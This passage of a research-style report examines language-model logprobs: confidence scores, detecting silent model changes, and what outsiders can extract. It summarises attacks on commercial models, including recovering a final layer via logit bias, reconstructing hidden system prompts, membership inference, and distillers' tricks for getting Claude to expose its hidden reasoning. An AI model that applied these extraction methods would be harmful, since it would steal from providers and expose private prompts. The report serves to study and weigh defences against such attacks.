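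Kamthan's tests with other thresholds suggest that the score mainly reduced the number of searches. With a very high threshold, the system averaged 2.88 searches per trivia question and matched 40.0% of the reference answers. The normal threshold gave the same accuracy with 1.81 searches, more than a third fewer.

Logprobs would have made this even cheaper. Claude doesn't return them, so the system had to request each answer three times. The trivia run took about 1,086 calls and cost $1.42. With logprobs, it could have used one call per answer, or about 362 in total.

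Wang and colleagues' fact-checking system also searches selectively. It answers without searching when the model's token probabilities and explanations both suggest that its answer is correct. FIRE, an earlier system, uses the model's stated confidence to decide whether to search. When the two systems used the same search tool and differed only in the confidence signal, the new system did better on three benchmarks with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

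The benefit was much smaller with a stronger model. On false claims from one benchmark, the new system raised GPT-3.5-turbo's F1 score from 0.23 to 0.66, but GPT-4.1's only from 0.65 to 0.68. A weak model that is confidently wrong gains a lot from a better way to decide when to search. Stronger models already caught most of the same false claims using their stated confidence, so the result may not carry over to the models that providers sell now.

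Alves and Vermeersch, Ibrahim and Zaki, *Pinocchio*, Kamthan, and Wang and colleagues all measured these gains on benchmarks, and none compared a deployed product with and without a score. A benchmark has fixed questions with known answers, while a product's users change what they ask, and its reviewers get tired, work under time pressure and may defer to the model.

### When people see the score

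A product can show a confidence score to the person making the decision instead of using it to route cases. That person might trust the model more when it is likely to be right and less when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers call this calibrated trust and measure it separately from whether the final decisions improve.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked people to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000, with advice from a statistical model that was about as accurate as they were. Seeing the model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it, but did not by itself improve their decisions. The researchers suggest that better decisions may also require people to know something the model does not.

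*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) found a similar result with language models. The 301 participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. With ordinary explanations, their estimates were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities on the same questions. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling which answers were right.

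The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They kept only the explanations whose wording matched the model's token probabilities. This simulated a product that turns logprobs into words. With these explanations, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to correct the model, and they chose its answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. By the cost rule above, reviews like these do more harm than good, because they cost money and add errors. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps only people who can find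 a better one.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions using responses from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could check the responses by opening links or searching the web. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw one uncertainty figure for the whole response, a third saw a figure for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded red according to their logprobs.

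| Display | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One figure for the response | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A figure for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading for each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading by logprob made people agree with the model more often, with no sign that this happened only when the model was right. Showing figures for reasoning steps reduced the chance that a participant opened a link from 56% to 32%. People seem to have used the display instead of looking at a source.

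Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used common methods without selecting scores for how well they predicted errors, so more accurate scores might have helped. Their experiment is still a fair test of what a developer would get by showing users raw logprobs.

People respond to a model's apparent certainty. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI system was more certain, whether or not it explained its advice. A general warning applies to every answer, so it doesn't help people choose between answers. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), information about the risks of language models lowered trust among 500 people looking for health information, but it didn't make them more confident about when to rely on a model.

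These experiments give developers a reason to use scores inside the program, which can send a case to a specialist or start a search when the score is low. The person who handles the case can then check the source without first seeing a number that makes the answer look fine.

### Detecting a silent change to the model

Logprobs can also show that the model behind an API has changed, even if they predict errors poorly. A provider may update a model, compress it to save money or move it to different hardware without changing its name. A developer who only reads the answers may not notice for weeks.

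The method that Chauvin and colleagues developed sends the model the single letter "x" and asks for one token with its logprobs. Because logprobs vary a little between identical requests, the method repeats the request and averages the logprob of each token. It then compares the averages from two periods:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens the API returned, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average logprobs of token $i$ in the two periods. Suppose three tokens averaged −0.20, −2.10 and −4.00 last week and −0.35, −1.80 and −3.85 this week. The absolute differences are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.15, so $S$ is 0.20.

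To find out whether 0.20 is more than ordinary variation, the method pools the responses from both weeks, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates $S$. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a value of 0.20 or more, the model has probably changed.

The researchers tested this on 290 versions of five open-weight models, each altered by training it slightly further, removing some of its parameters, or adding random noise. The method could detect a change as small as one step of additional training. Its overall AUROC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test using 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for one comparing longer written responses. All three were worse at detecting LoRA, a lighter form of training that changes the parameters much less.

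The methods differ most in cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with logprobs, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the written responses. With logprobs, a small developer could afford to check every model it uses.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, 34 of them on open-weight models. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. They could not confirm the changes. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, replied that they could not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

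The monitoring used a much stricter rule than the laboratory test to avoid false alarms. It reported a change only if $S$ was above 1 and far outside its usual range. An average logprob shift of 1 means a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. Smaller changes would have gone unreported, so the result for OpenAI doesn't show that its models stayed the same.

A silent change matters because a threshold is only known to work for the model on which the developer tested it. After an update, the API may return the same range of scores even though the answers are right less often. In an extreme example, the medical exam results described earlier, automating answers with a probability of about 0.96 would cost 1.4 per answer with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-3.5 if each error costs 20. Most silent changes are probably much smaller than the difference between those two models, but a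 threshold set close to the break-even point can fail after a small one.

Logprob tracking shows developers when to test the threshold again, but not whether a change made the answers worse, or even whether it affected the model or only the hardware. Tracking also works only while the API returns logprobs. Checks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter became more expensive in September 2025, when the models began to require at least 16 output tokens per request.

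Developers without logprobs can instead check a sample of the answers their product has automated, which Alves and Vermeersch recommend in any case. If 95% of automated answers are right, a sample of 200 should contain about 10 errors. If accuracy has fallen to 88%, it should contain about 24, which is enough of a difference to notice. At 2 per review, the sample costs 400, and errors continue to reach users until someone has checked the sample. However, this method measures accuracy directly, and it works with models such as GPT-6.2 Astra that return only text.

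## What can outsiders extract from returned probabilities?

Developers can use logprobs to notice a silent change to a model, but logprobs also contain information about the model itself. Researchers have used them to recover part of a commercial model's parameters and to reconstruct hidden prompts. How strong a reason this is to withhold logprobs depends on what else the API allows. The most precise extraction from a language model also relied on a feature that lets developers raise or lower the probability of chosen tokens.

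### An early warning from small classifiers

In 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company called BigML offered services for training classifiers and querying them through an API, which returned a label and a confidence value. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that these confidence values could be enough to copy the classifier. The simplest case is a logistic regression with inputs $x_i$, weights $w_i$ and an offset $\beta$. Its probability $p$ satisfies

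$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_dx_d+\beta$$

An outsider knows the inputs and the returned probability, so each response gives an equation in the unknown weights. With $d$ inputs there are $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ suitable responses determine them all. On Amazon's service, researchers copied a digit-recognition model they had trained. Copying it took 650 queries, 70 seconds and 7 cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

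A label shows only which side of a boundary an input falls on. Without confidence values, copying a two-class model by the most precise method took about 2,050 queries on average, about 50 times as many as with them. Models with more classes took about 26,000. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, 26,000 queries would have cost $2.60, so withholding the numbers made copying slower but still cheap. Rounding the probabilities hindered copying less. At four or five decimal places they were as useful to the copier as exact ones, and at two or three they were still far more useful than labels.

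Tramèr and colleagues also warned that a copy of a spam or malware filter can help people evade the original. Similarly, returned probabilities can help people search for inputs that defeat a language model's safeguards.

The neural networks in these experiments had only about a thousand parameters. Large language models have billions, in many layers that no one can solve as a simple set of equations, but their final step is almost as simple as a logistic regression.

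### Why the final layer leaks

A language model's final layer multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get the logits, $z=Wh$. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while the hidden state has only a few thousand numbers, so the logits cannot all vary independently.

Suppose a toy model has a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of four tokens. Its logits for three prompts might be (1, 2, 3, 0), (3, 1, 4, 5) and (4, 3, 7, 5). The last list is the sum of the other two. Any further list will also be a weighted sum of the first two, because the model computes all four logits from only two numbers. An outsider can therefore find the length of the hidden state, also called the model's width, by counting how many lists are independent of each other.

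The same lists reveal the final matrix, with one ambiguity. For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$Wh=(WG)(G^{-1}h)$$

A model with final matrix $WG$ and suitably adjusted hidden states would give exactly the same outputs as the real one. An outsider can therefore recover $W$ only up to an unknown transformation $G$.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, turned this into a working attack. They first tried it on six open-weight models and found the width to within one in five cases. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where they found 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model really uses only 757 of its dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then tested five of its commercial models:

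| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers carried out the full recovery only on ada and babbage, and later deleted the data.

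Finlayson and colleagues found the same leak independently. From nearly 6,000 outputs of another version of gpt-3.5-turbo, they first estimated its width at 4,600 to 4,650. They then guessed that the true width was 4,096, the figure mentioned earlier, because developers tend to choose powers of two and faulty outputs would make the estimate too high. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence of the model's size, because a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token could be much larger.

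### What stayed secret

The final layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model, it has about 131 million parameters (a vocabulary of 32,000 times a width of 4,096), or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their method to earlier layers, which are not linear. They also see no immediate practical consequence of learning the final layer, though they suggest that knowing it might make other attacks easier. They present the result mainly as proof that outsiders can recover exact information about a commercial model.

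Even removing most of the ambiguity in the final layer is far more expensive. Most language models rescale the hidden state just before the last step, placing it on the surface of a sphere. The final matrix stretches that sphere into an ellipse in thousands of dimensions. An outsider who found the exact ellipse would know the matrix up to a rotation or reflection. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimated that the necessary outputs would cost $1,056 for babbage-002 and about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, the outputs would cost more than $16 million, and fitting the ellipse would then take thousands of years on the hardware they used.

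### What OpenAI and Google changed

At the time, OpenAI's API returned at most five logprobs per token, far fewer than the whole vocabulary. The attack got around this limit with logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen amount to a token's logit. Developers use it to block unwanted words or steer a model towards certain answers, but it can also push an unlikely token into the returned list. Subtracting the known bias then gives the token's original logit relative to the others.

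According to the researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited the use of logit bias and logprobs together; OpenAI did so by stopping the bias from affecting the returned logprobs. Anthropic had nothing to fix because it had never offered logit bias.

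These changes made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it. A developer who can bias tokens but sees only text can still work out a token's logit by measuring how much bias makes the model choose it. The best version of this method that Carlini and colleagues tested used 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when logprobs were available. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that an older, less efficient version would cost $16,384 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, compared with $410 to $2,724 with logprobs. They also noted that this cost arises only once, because after someone maps the space containing a model's outputs and publishes it, anyone can reconstruct a full output from a few thousand logits instead of 100,000.

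Logit bias matters more than logprobs for this leak of the model's final layer. A provider that withholds logprobs but keeps logit bias is still exposed, though the attack costs more. As far as anyone knew in 2024, a provider could close the leak by removing logit bias and still return logprobs. Protecting the final layer is therefore a poor reason to withdraw logprobs altogether, although Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might also reveal logits.

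### What the defences cost honest developers

| Defence | Effect on recovering the final layer | Cost to honest developers |
|---|---|---|
| Return fewer alternatives | With one logprob per token and only a weak bias allowed, the attack still works but takes four times as many queries and is less precise | Too few probabilities to compare labels |
| Round the logprobs | No effect on attacks that read only text | Small, except for rare outcomes |
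| Add noise to the logits | Enough noise prevents the attack | Less accurate scores |
| Forbid logit bias and logprobs in the same request | Makes the attack about ten times as expensive | No scores for steered answers |
| Remove logit bias | No known attack remained in 2024 | No fine control over word choice |
| Add false dimensions to the hidden state | Makes the model look wider than it is | Almost none |

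Noise distorts the probabilities that developers want. Suppose a model gives one of two labels a probability of 0.90, and noise shifts the gap between their logits by 0.5 up or down. The developer then sees 0.94 or 0.85. If the developer sends cases below 0.90 to a human reviewer, the direction of the noise would determine whether this case is reviewed. Repeating the request would not help, because the provider would have to add the same noise each time to stop an attacker from averaging it out. Carlini and colleagues found that noise made the recovered layer less accurate, but they did not measure how much it would harm real products.

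Ordinary variation in the responses to identical requests already offers some protection. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that dealing with this variation raised the cost of mapping gpt-3.5-turbo's outputs from $512 to $2,724.

Rounding does less harm to developers. Two decimal places are enough for a threshold of 0.90, but a fraud probability of 0.003 would become 0. Storing a model's parameters at lower precision also introduces small errors, but Carlini and colleagues found LLaMA 7B's width just as easily when they stored its parameters in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16.

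Removing logit bias gives the strongest protection without changing the uncertainty signals. It takes away a useful feature, but a provider could keep part of it by letting developers list forbidden tokens. Providers could instead limit how many requests with logit bias each customer makes, or look for suspicious patterns. A limit would require tracking every customer's queries, and one person could spread requests over several accounts.

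### The same leak as a check on the provider

Closing the leak would also deprive outsiders of a way to check which model they are using. Each model's outputs lie in a space specific to that model, which works as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues used this signature to tell apart versions of one small model saved at different points in its training.

The signature can also show what kind of change a provider has made, which the logprob tracking described earlier cannot. If the logits change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or only part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. An auditor could use the same test to catch a company that sells access to someone else's open-weight model in breach of the model's licence. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that these benefits outweigh the harm to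 providers, since knowing a model's width does not help a competitor improve its own model.

The ellipse makes a better signature because it is hard to copy. In tests on four open-weight models, each output always fit the ellipse of the model that produced it several orders of magnitude more closely than it fit the other models' ellipses. The 2025 work on ellipses suggests that a provider could give its ellipse to a trusted third party, which could judge whether a disputed output came from the provider's model. The check uses logprobs, so it would not work on models that return only text.

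### Recovering hidden prompts

Many products put instructions in front of the user's message, and the companies that write these instructions often want to keep them private. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that next-token probabilities retain traces of all the preceding text. When they replaced one word near the start of a Wikipedia passage with a synonym, the probabilities many words later still differed slightly, mostly for tokens the model was very unlikely to choose.

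"Language Model Inversion" trained a second model to guess prompts from the probabilities returned for them. That model recovered 27% of unseen prompts word for word from Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model. Many of its other guesses had the right structure but the wrong details. For example, it reconstructed a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as a question about *The Catcher in the Rye*.

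Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved on this by using the probabilities at many steps of the answer instead of one. Some words in a prompt affect the output only later on. They also used the fact that outputs lie in a narrow space, which cut the number of logprobs needed per step for gpt-3.5-turbo from about 100,000 to about 4,600. They compared three methods on the chat version of Llama 2:

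| Method | What the outsider sees | General instructions recovered exactly | Coding prompts | Prompts testing helpfulness and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Logprobs at one step | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text only | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Nazir and colleagues | Logprobs at up to 64 steps | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) introduced the text-only method, which uses a model's replies to ordinary questions and never asks the model to reveal its instructions. A simpler text-only method that Morris and colleagues tried a year earlier recovered no prompts exactly. Withholding logprobs therefore substantially reduces the risk that outsiders will recover prompts, but no longer eliminates that risk.

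Later work has made the text-only approach easier, still without logprobs. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes a method that needs no training and only five outputs, compared with 64 for Zhang and colleagues' method. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) covers both an outsider who sees a single answer and a user who collects many answers produced under the same hidden instructions. *PTP* (2026) trains a model to write backwards, from the end of a response to the prompt.

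Logprobs also help less in recovering the prompts that companies most want to protect. Nazir and colleagues tested two collections of system prompts, the standing instructions that define a product. They scored each guess from 0 to 100 by how many of its tokens matched the original. On the first collection, their logprob method scored 38 and the text-only method scored 25. On the second, logprobs made almost no difference, with scores of 34 and 32.

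The inverter lost its advantage on a model whose outputs it had not been trained on. With Mistral 7B as the target, it scored 38 on general instructions, compared with 61 for the text-only method. An outsider who wanted to exploit logprobs would therefore have to collect many training examples from the target itself.

Returning only a short list of alternatives protects well against these methods. Morris and colleagues found that reconstruction was poor until they gave the inverter almost all the probabilities. The 5 or 20 alternatives that OpenAI and Google have returned are a tiny part of a 100,000-token vocabulary, and an outsider would again need logit bias to get the rest. Nazir and colleagues say that removing logit bias would block their attack.

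In 2023, Morris and colleagues thought the only foolproof protection was to return text alone and fix the temperature at zero, so that the model always chooses the most likely token. Honest developers would then lose both logprobs and the ability to resample. Given the newer text-only methods, even this protection would probably be incomplete.

The risk of revealing a hidden prompt also depends on who receives the logprobs. A provider returns them to the developer, who usually wrote the prompt. The developer's users see them only if the product passes them on, so a developer can use logprobs internally to route doubtful cases without giving users any more information about the prompt. The risk is greater for instructions that the provider adds, because the developer is an outsider to those.

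### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Probabilities can also suggest whether a model was trained on a particular text. Testing for this is called membership inference. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. If the tokens of an unpublished report have an average logprob of −0.5 (a typical probability of 0.61), while those of similar reports average −3.0 (0.05), the model may have been trained on that report. An author could use such a test to look for unauthorized copying, and someone else could use it to find out whether a private record was in the training data.

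High probabilities are easy to misread as proof that the model was trained on a particular document. A standard legal notice would get high probabilities even if the contract it came from was not in the training data, because thousands of other documents contain nearly the same words. The tester needs comparable texts that were certainly not in the training data, and these are hard to find when the provider does not disclose that data.

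The test is difficult to run on current APIs because it needs the probability of each token in a text that the tester supplies, while the APIs return logprobs for tokens that the model generates. OpenAI's API once returned both, but the company stopped offering them together in 2023, according to Carlini and colleagues. A tester can still submit the text up to a given token and check whether the next one is among the returned alternatives. This takes a request for every token and gives no value for tokens outside the list. The model gave those tokens low probability, so without their values the tester loses much of the evidence that the text was not in the training data.

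Copying a smaller model can expose its training data more directly. Tramèr and colleagues studied kernel logistic regression, a type of classifier that stores some of its training examples as part of the model, so copying the classifier also recovered information about those examples. Language models do not store documents in this form, so recovering a final layer does not expose training texts in the same way.

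## How much do probabilities help a rival copy a model?

Distillation lets a rival benefit from a model without recovering its parameters or prompts. The rival trains its own model on the other model's answers. Probabilities make this training more efficient when the rival sees enough of them, and outside observers suspect that providers stopped returning logprobs because they feared distillation. But the largest distillation campaigns on record targeted Claude, whose API has never returned logprobs.

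### Learning from text and from probabilities

*StatLLaMA* (2026) describes two ways to train a copy (the student) from the original model (the teacher). In sequence-level distillation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's written answers, which any API returns. In word-level distillation, the student learns to match, at every step, the teacher's next-token probabilities, which closed APIs often don't provide.

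When the student learns from text, it reads the prompt and part of the answer, then gives a probability $q_y$ to the token $y$ that the teacher wrote next. The training loss is $-\ln q_y$, which is small if the student expected that token. When the student learns from probabilities, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) gives for one token as

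$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_{v=1}^{V}p_v\,(\ln p_v-\ln q_v)$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $p_v$ and $q_v$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token $v$. The divergence is zero when $p_v = q_v$ for every token. Training lowers the average divergence over all positions in the text.

Take the customer message from earlier, to which the teacher gave probabilities of 0.62 for "billing", 0.30 for "technical" and 0.08 for "other". Suppose the student gives 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The divergence is then about 0.11 nats. Under either method, a training step pushes each label's logit by an amount proportional to the target minus the student's probability. With text, the target is 1 for the label the teacher wrote and 0 for the others:

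| What the student learns from | Push on "billing" | Push on "technical" | Push on "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher wrote "billing" | +0.60 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Teacher wrote "technical" | −0.40 | +0.60 | −0.20 |
| Teacher wrote "other" | −0.40 | −0.40 | +0.80 |
| Teacher's probabilities | +0.22 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

The average of the first three rows, weighted by how often the teacher writes each label, equals the fourth row. Training on text therefore gives the student the right correction on average, while training on the full distribution gives it every time. Any one text sample can move the student's probabilities in the wrong direction. If the teacher happens to write "technical", for example, the student raises a probability that was already too high.

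Probabilities help a rival most where several continuations are plausible. If the teacher gives the next token a probability of 0.99, the text alone contains almost all the information. The token probabilities in a reasoning model's final answer are often close to 1, so they would add little for a rival.

Word-level distillation also requires the two models to share a vocabulary, because it compares their probabilities token by token. A rival whose model splits words differently has to convert the teacher's probabilities first, but it can train on the teacher's text directly.

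### What the top 5 or 20 leave out

When OpenAI and Google returned logprobs, they gave at most 20 alternatives per token. *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that a student trained on such a list either ignores the remaining probability or rescales the listed values to sum to 1. Suppose the list contains only the five most likely tokens, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, which add up to 0.85. Rescaling raises the first to 0.59 and sets every unlisted token to 0, which makes the student overconfident. Ignoring the remainder has the same effect, because the student can lower its loss by moving all its probability onto the listed tokens.

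*Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) measured the damage by training several students with 300 million parameters from scratch and varying how many of the teacher's probabilities they saw:

| Probabilities per token | Result |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training on text) | Baseline |
| Fewer than 25 | Worse than the baseline |
| About 300 | Starts to approach the full distribution |
| Whole vocabulary | Best |

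A rival who used 5 or 20 alternatives in this simple way might therefore do better without them. But the baseline students learned from ordinary text, not from a teacher's answers, and they were far smaller than the models a serious competitor would train. The experiment also doesn't show how many fewer answers a rival would have to buy if each came with 20 probabilities per token.

A careful rival could avoid the overconfidence. In the example, the API's list also reveals that all the unlisted tokens together have a probability of 0.15. The rival can treat them as one group and train the student to give the group 0.15:

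$$\sum_{v\in K}p_v\ln\frac{p_v}{q_v}+p_{\text{rest}}\ln\frac{p_{\text{rest}}}{q_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $K$ is the set of listed tokens. The student then learns the correct probabilities for those tokens, and gradually learns from the teacher's written text how to divide the remaining probability among the other tokens.

Developers who have full access to the teacher often shorten the list themselves. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) keeps only the teacher's top logits because the full set is too large to store and transfer. Storing every logit for a billion tokens of training text would take 200 terabytes, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per value. Storing 20 alternatives for each token would take 120 gigabytes, at six bytes per alternative to include its identity. A shortened list is evidently useful, though developers with full access can keep far more than 20 entries.

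### The campaigns against Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies wanted Claude's skill at coding, using tools and reasoning through long tasks. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which turned hidden reasoning into training text.

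The numbers had grown by September, when Anthropic, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), described further campaigns:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Uses Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collecting written reasoning, building research tools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Answering its own customers, collecting reasoning |
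| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Answering its own customers, collecting reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Cleaning reasoning data, grading answers |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Creating training examples, grading answers |

Most of these companies wanted the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning between text tags. Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited an API feature that returned a coded reference to the hidden reasoning so that a later request could build on it. They saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into text.

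Some companies didn't need to query Claude; SenseTime, for example, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with it from data vendors. Even if Claude had offered logprobs, these transcripts would have included them only if the original customer had requested and stored them.

Anthropic has also measured how much reasoning text helps a student model. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while a student trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Withholding the full reasoning therefore lowered the student's score by 8.6 percentage points, but it isn't clear how much of the total gain that was without the student's score before distillation. Anthropic has published no similar comparison for logprobs.

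Anthropic's later defences therefore focus on reasoning text. New API accounts can no longer edit the conversation before Claude's reasoning, and automatic classifiers block attempts to extract that reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that early evidence suggests the company's new methods cut the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%.

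These defences affect honest developers too. According to 许, the classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, which could still be several hundred in every million, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests. Some developers also have to change their software, but most can keep working as before, whereas removing logprobs takes them away from everyone who used them.

### What the US agencies recommend

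In a joint cybersecurity advisory on September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of copying American models on an industrial scale. The agencies wrote that the companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

The agencies' list of targets includes models that returned logprobs, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and the later Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, which returns only text. Their lists of what DeepSeek and Moonshot took include reasoning, mathematics, legal work and software engineering, but not probabilities. Someone could still have collected logprobs from GPT-4o. OpenAI and Google could settle the question by checking whether the accounts they banned for distillation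 had requested logprobs.

The advisory's three main recommendations are to detect suspicious use, subtly alter the responses to suspected distillers, and share intelligence between companies. The altered responses can have shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, or a different style. None of the three recommendations calls for limiting returned probabilities or hiding reasoning text from ordinary customers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the mitigations in more detail, including rate limits, access controls and "output obfuscation". Output obfuscation comes closest to a limit on logprobs, since it could include rounding or removing numbers.

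The agencies want providers to make these changes without telling the suspected distiller, who could otherwise switch to another account. This gives providers a reason to withhold logprobs even if logprobs didn't help train a student, because averaged logprobs can reveal very small changes to a model for a few cents a year, as described earlier. The agencies say Chinese companies already test answers for signs of such countermeasures, and logprobs could make some of those tests cheaper.

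Withholding logprobs would also make it harder for honest developers to notice if a provider secretly gave them worse answers. SecureWorld points out that this could happen to a large business customer if the provider mistook it for a distiller.

### Doubts about the official account

The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The agencies and Anthropic agree that distillation itself is legitimate, but they object to the fake accounts, the breaches of the providers' terms and the scale of the copying.

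SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no direct evidence for their claim that the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models from which DeepSeek took data to train R1 and V3. But they say R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, so GPT-5 can't have contributed to the original R1. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

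It is harder to judge how much of China's progress distillation explains. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development, and Anthropic said in February that Chinese advances depend on it "in significant part", but neither gives a measurement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also criticizes the disclosures for not quantifying distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

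The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the copying mattered. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected, and Moonshot and DeepSeek used some of theirs to answer their own customers. But Anthropic says it found large gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Measuring the effect would require training the same Chinese model with and without Claude's outputs, and only the companies could do that with their own models and data.

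Computing power also matters. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that DeepSeek's V4 came out late because the company failed to train it on Huawei's chips and had to return to Nvidia's. Access to copied answers didn't prevent that delay. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that foreign companies could not replicate the full capabilities of American models by copying answers, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

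Anthropic is an interested party, since it competes with the accused companies and has used the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports. But 许 reports that Anthropic also gave up meaningful revenue by turning away paying distillers who would have used trillions of tokens.

### Does withholding logprobs slow a rival down?

The campaigns against Claude show that a rival can copy useful abilities without logprobs. Nobody could request logprobs from Claude, so the campaigns can't show whether having them would have helped. Withholding logprobs may still make copying harder, but a provider should probably protect reasoning text first, since the campaigns used it to copy Claude.

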